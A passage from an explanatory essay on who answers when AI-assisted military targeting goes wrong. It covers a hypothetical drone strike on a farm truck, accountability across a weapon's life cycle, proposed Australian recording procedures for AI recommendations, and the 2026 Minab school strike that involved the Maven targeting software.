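The drone operator could easily end up in the same position, because the evidence against her is the easiest to find. The log contains her name and the 14 seconds she took, while the 20-second limit may have been a spoken order and the software's error rates may be in a contractor's files. The inquiry into the Uruzgan strike did better because it criticised the headquarters as well as the drone crew.

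An approval step can make matters worse if an army adds it mainly to have someone to blame. Investigators would need to check what the operator could see and how long she had to decide, and also ask what would have happened to her if she had kept refusing to approve strikes.

### Should designers, testers and buyers answer too?

One reply to both Sparrow and Elish is to look beyond the moment of the attack. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, argues that people have the least control over an autonomous weapon when an army uses it, and the most during political decisions, early research, and development. It therefore says investigators should trace a failure back through the weapon's whole life. It also recommends holding a weapon back at each stage until its makers can show that soldiers will be able to use it properly and notice when it goes wrong.

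For the farm truck, the trail might look like this:

| Stage | What went wrong | Who could answer for it | Likely form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers trained the software on few pictures of farm vehicles | Manufacturer | Repairs, contract penalties |
| Testing | Testers used roads with no civilian traffic | Official who certified the software | Loss of the post |
| Procurement | The army bought the software without asking for its false-alert rate | Official who signed the contract | Discipline |
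| Deployment | The commander set a 20-second limit | Commander | Discipline, possibly prosecution |
| Use | The operator approved a farm truck | Operator | Retraining, discipline or prosecution, depending on what she saw |

This account is fairer than one that includes only the operator. But criminal law becomes much less useful towards the top of the table, because an engineer who chose training pictures three years earlier did not know that these six people would die. American manufacturers also have some protection from lawsuits. In 1988 the US Supreme Court held that a military supplier is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. And if responsibility is spread over hundreds of people, each of them can blame the others.

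The Hoover Institution essay takes air-crash investigations as its model. Investigators establish whether the user or the technology failed, then use the logs to find out who was responsible for the poor training or the faulty part. This is a good model for tracing causes. But under international aviation rules, the purpose of a crash investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, which is one reason pilots and engineers talk to investigators. Crash investigators also do not work for the airline, whereas armies usually investigate themselves. To copy aviation, an army would need a safety inquiry separate from any prosecution, and investigators from outside the chain of command.

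### What should a unit record?

In 2026, The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, published an essay about a commander who has to decide whether to act on an AI recommendation. An ally supplied the model, which gives the target a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds and the legal officer has 30. Neither knows whether to apply the ally's standard or their own, because published Australian doctrine does not specify what is expected of a commander in this position.

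The essay drafts five procedures that units could adapt while they wait for that doctrine:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and any warning about where the data came from. The commander acknowledges each item before authorising the attack.
- Staff attach a flag if the training data are of unknown origin, if an ally provided them or if someone has recently updated the model. The flag does not stop the attack, but the unit has to document more and may have to review the strike afterwards.
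- A second officer must also authorise the attack if the expected harm to civilians is above a set level, or if the recommendation comes from an ally. The procedure limits how long this may take.
- The legal officer asks five questions, including whether the evidence identifies a lawful target without the AI, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.
- After the strike, the unit records the model, its confidence score, the evidence used to verify the target and any flag on the data. A higher headquarters collects these records and looks for patterns.

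The question about what evidence exists without the AI is probably the most valuable, because it would expose an approval based only on the software's label. But five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds for each question and its answer. The essay reports no trials, so nobody knows whether officers could use the script at that speed. Reading out "0.94" might also make a target sound more certain than it is, since the score does not mean the attack has a 94 per cent chance of being lawful.

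The procedures also risk creating a record that is used to blame commanders for the model's failures. The commander would have acknowledged every item aloud, although the essay says that commanders neither built these tools nor can fully audit them. The pooled records would help, because ten similar mistakes in ten units would suggest a fault in the model rather than in the commanders. The essay also suggests a new legal review whenever a supplier updates or replaces a model.

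An inquiry into the farm truck would need more than the after-action record in the essay:

- **The video as the operator saw it**, with its delay and dropouts. A sharper copy from the drone's own memory could make a reasonable mistake look careless.
- **The software version and its settings.** Engineers could then run the same pictures through the same software and see whether it makes the same mistake.
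- **Every alert from that shift and her response to it.** If she had approved 60 in a row, or had five more waiting, the 14 seconds would look very different.
- **The times** at which the alert appeared, she approved it, the link failed and the drone hit the truck. These show whether she could still have called off the attack.
- **Orders, messages and test results**, which show who set the 20-second limit and what that person knew about its effects.

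Storing the video would be fairly easy. At 4 megabits a second, a half-hour flight takes up 900 megabytes, so a thousand of these flights a day would need less than one terabyte. Capturing the full record is harder, because an exploding drone destroys its own memory. The control station therefore has to save everything, and anything that happens after the link fails is lost unless another drone is filming. Ukrainian crews already upload video of their hits to earn points, but these clips leave out the alerts that operators rejected. Someone outside the unit should also keep a copy, since the unit may have reasons to lose embarrassing footage.

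### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli attacks on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, on land that had once been part of it. Within a week, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that American investigators thought US forces were probably responsible.

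Reported death tolls differ. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* cites Iranian claims of 168 to 180 dead, including teachers and parents, and notes the US government had not confirmed any figure. Later reports mostly say more than 150 people died, around 120 of them children. Much of this information comes from Iranian officials.

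The US military opened a formal investigation in March under a general from outside Central Command, which had carried out the attack. It has apparently not published any findings, so the public knows of them only through unnamed officials. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. According to these officials, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school because a series of small failures had left it on the target list.

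The military's records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and new entrances separated it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Before the war, the administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff had little time to check each one.

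The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the mistake.

### Did AI play a part?

AI was involved in preparing the attack, but there is no public evidence that it caused the mistake. Staff fed the site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Maven reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The officials told Bloomberg that some staff relied on its AI too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.

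Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter says that after the strike Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and that it has already caught some anomalies. This suggests that software could have helped, but not that Maven failed at a task it had been given. If the officials are right, the staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound, which is a form of automation bias.

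The case is therefore much better evidence about software at headquarters than about AI-assisted weapons. A wrong entry in that software can get past many people because each assumes that someone else, or the machine, has checked it. The case is poor evidence about the weapons because no drone misclassified an image, and the launch crew was not watching the school on a screen and approving a label.

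### Who knew about the school?

In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found no evidence of military use of the school, called the failure to verify the target more than negligence, and said the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The US Department of Defense declined to comment on the report, according to the Los Angeles Times.

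The mission's description is close to the Yugoslavia tribunal's recklessness standard, but it describes a state's conduct, and a criminal court would need a particular person who was aware of the risk. According to Bloomberg, the analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 did not choose the targets, and those who approved the attack may never have seen the analyst's note. A prosecutor cannot prove a guilty mind by combining one person's knowledge with another person's decision. The state's responsibility is much easier to argue, because the state had all the information and failed to bring it together.

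The two accounts also differ on why the Americans attacked the building. According to The Straits Times, the mission found that they relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. Bloomberg's sources describe an outdated classification. Both could be true, but the difference matters for blame. Someone should have questioned a new report about a commander that same week, whereas an outdated entry could have gone unchecked for years. To settle this, investigators would need the target's file as it stood on the day of the strike, including the source and date of each entry, what Maven displayed, and who approved the target.

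President Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. Even if he is right, the state may still be responsible, because its responsibility depends on whether the military did everything feasible to check the target. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so the American military would most likely have to bring any prosecution.

Within a week of the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a war-crimes investigation, but the official investigation has moved slowly. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed part of it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes this part as an intelligence review, while *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, calls it the final phase. In September, Bloomberg's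 sources said the report had been nearly complete for months. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless they concern separate reviews.

According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, senior Pentagon officials intended in October to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The House committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. The House wording is weak because the 30 days do not begin while the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on.
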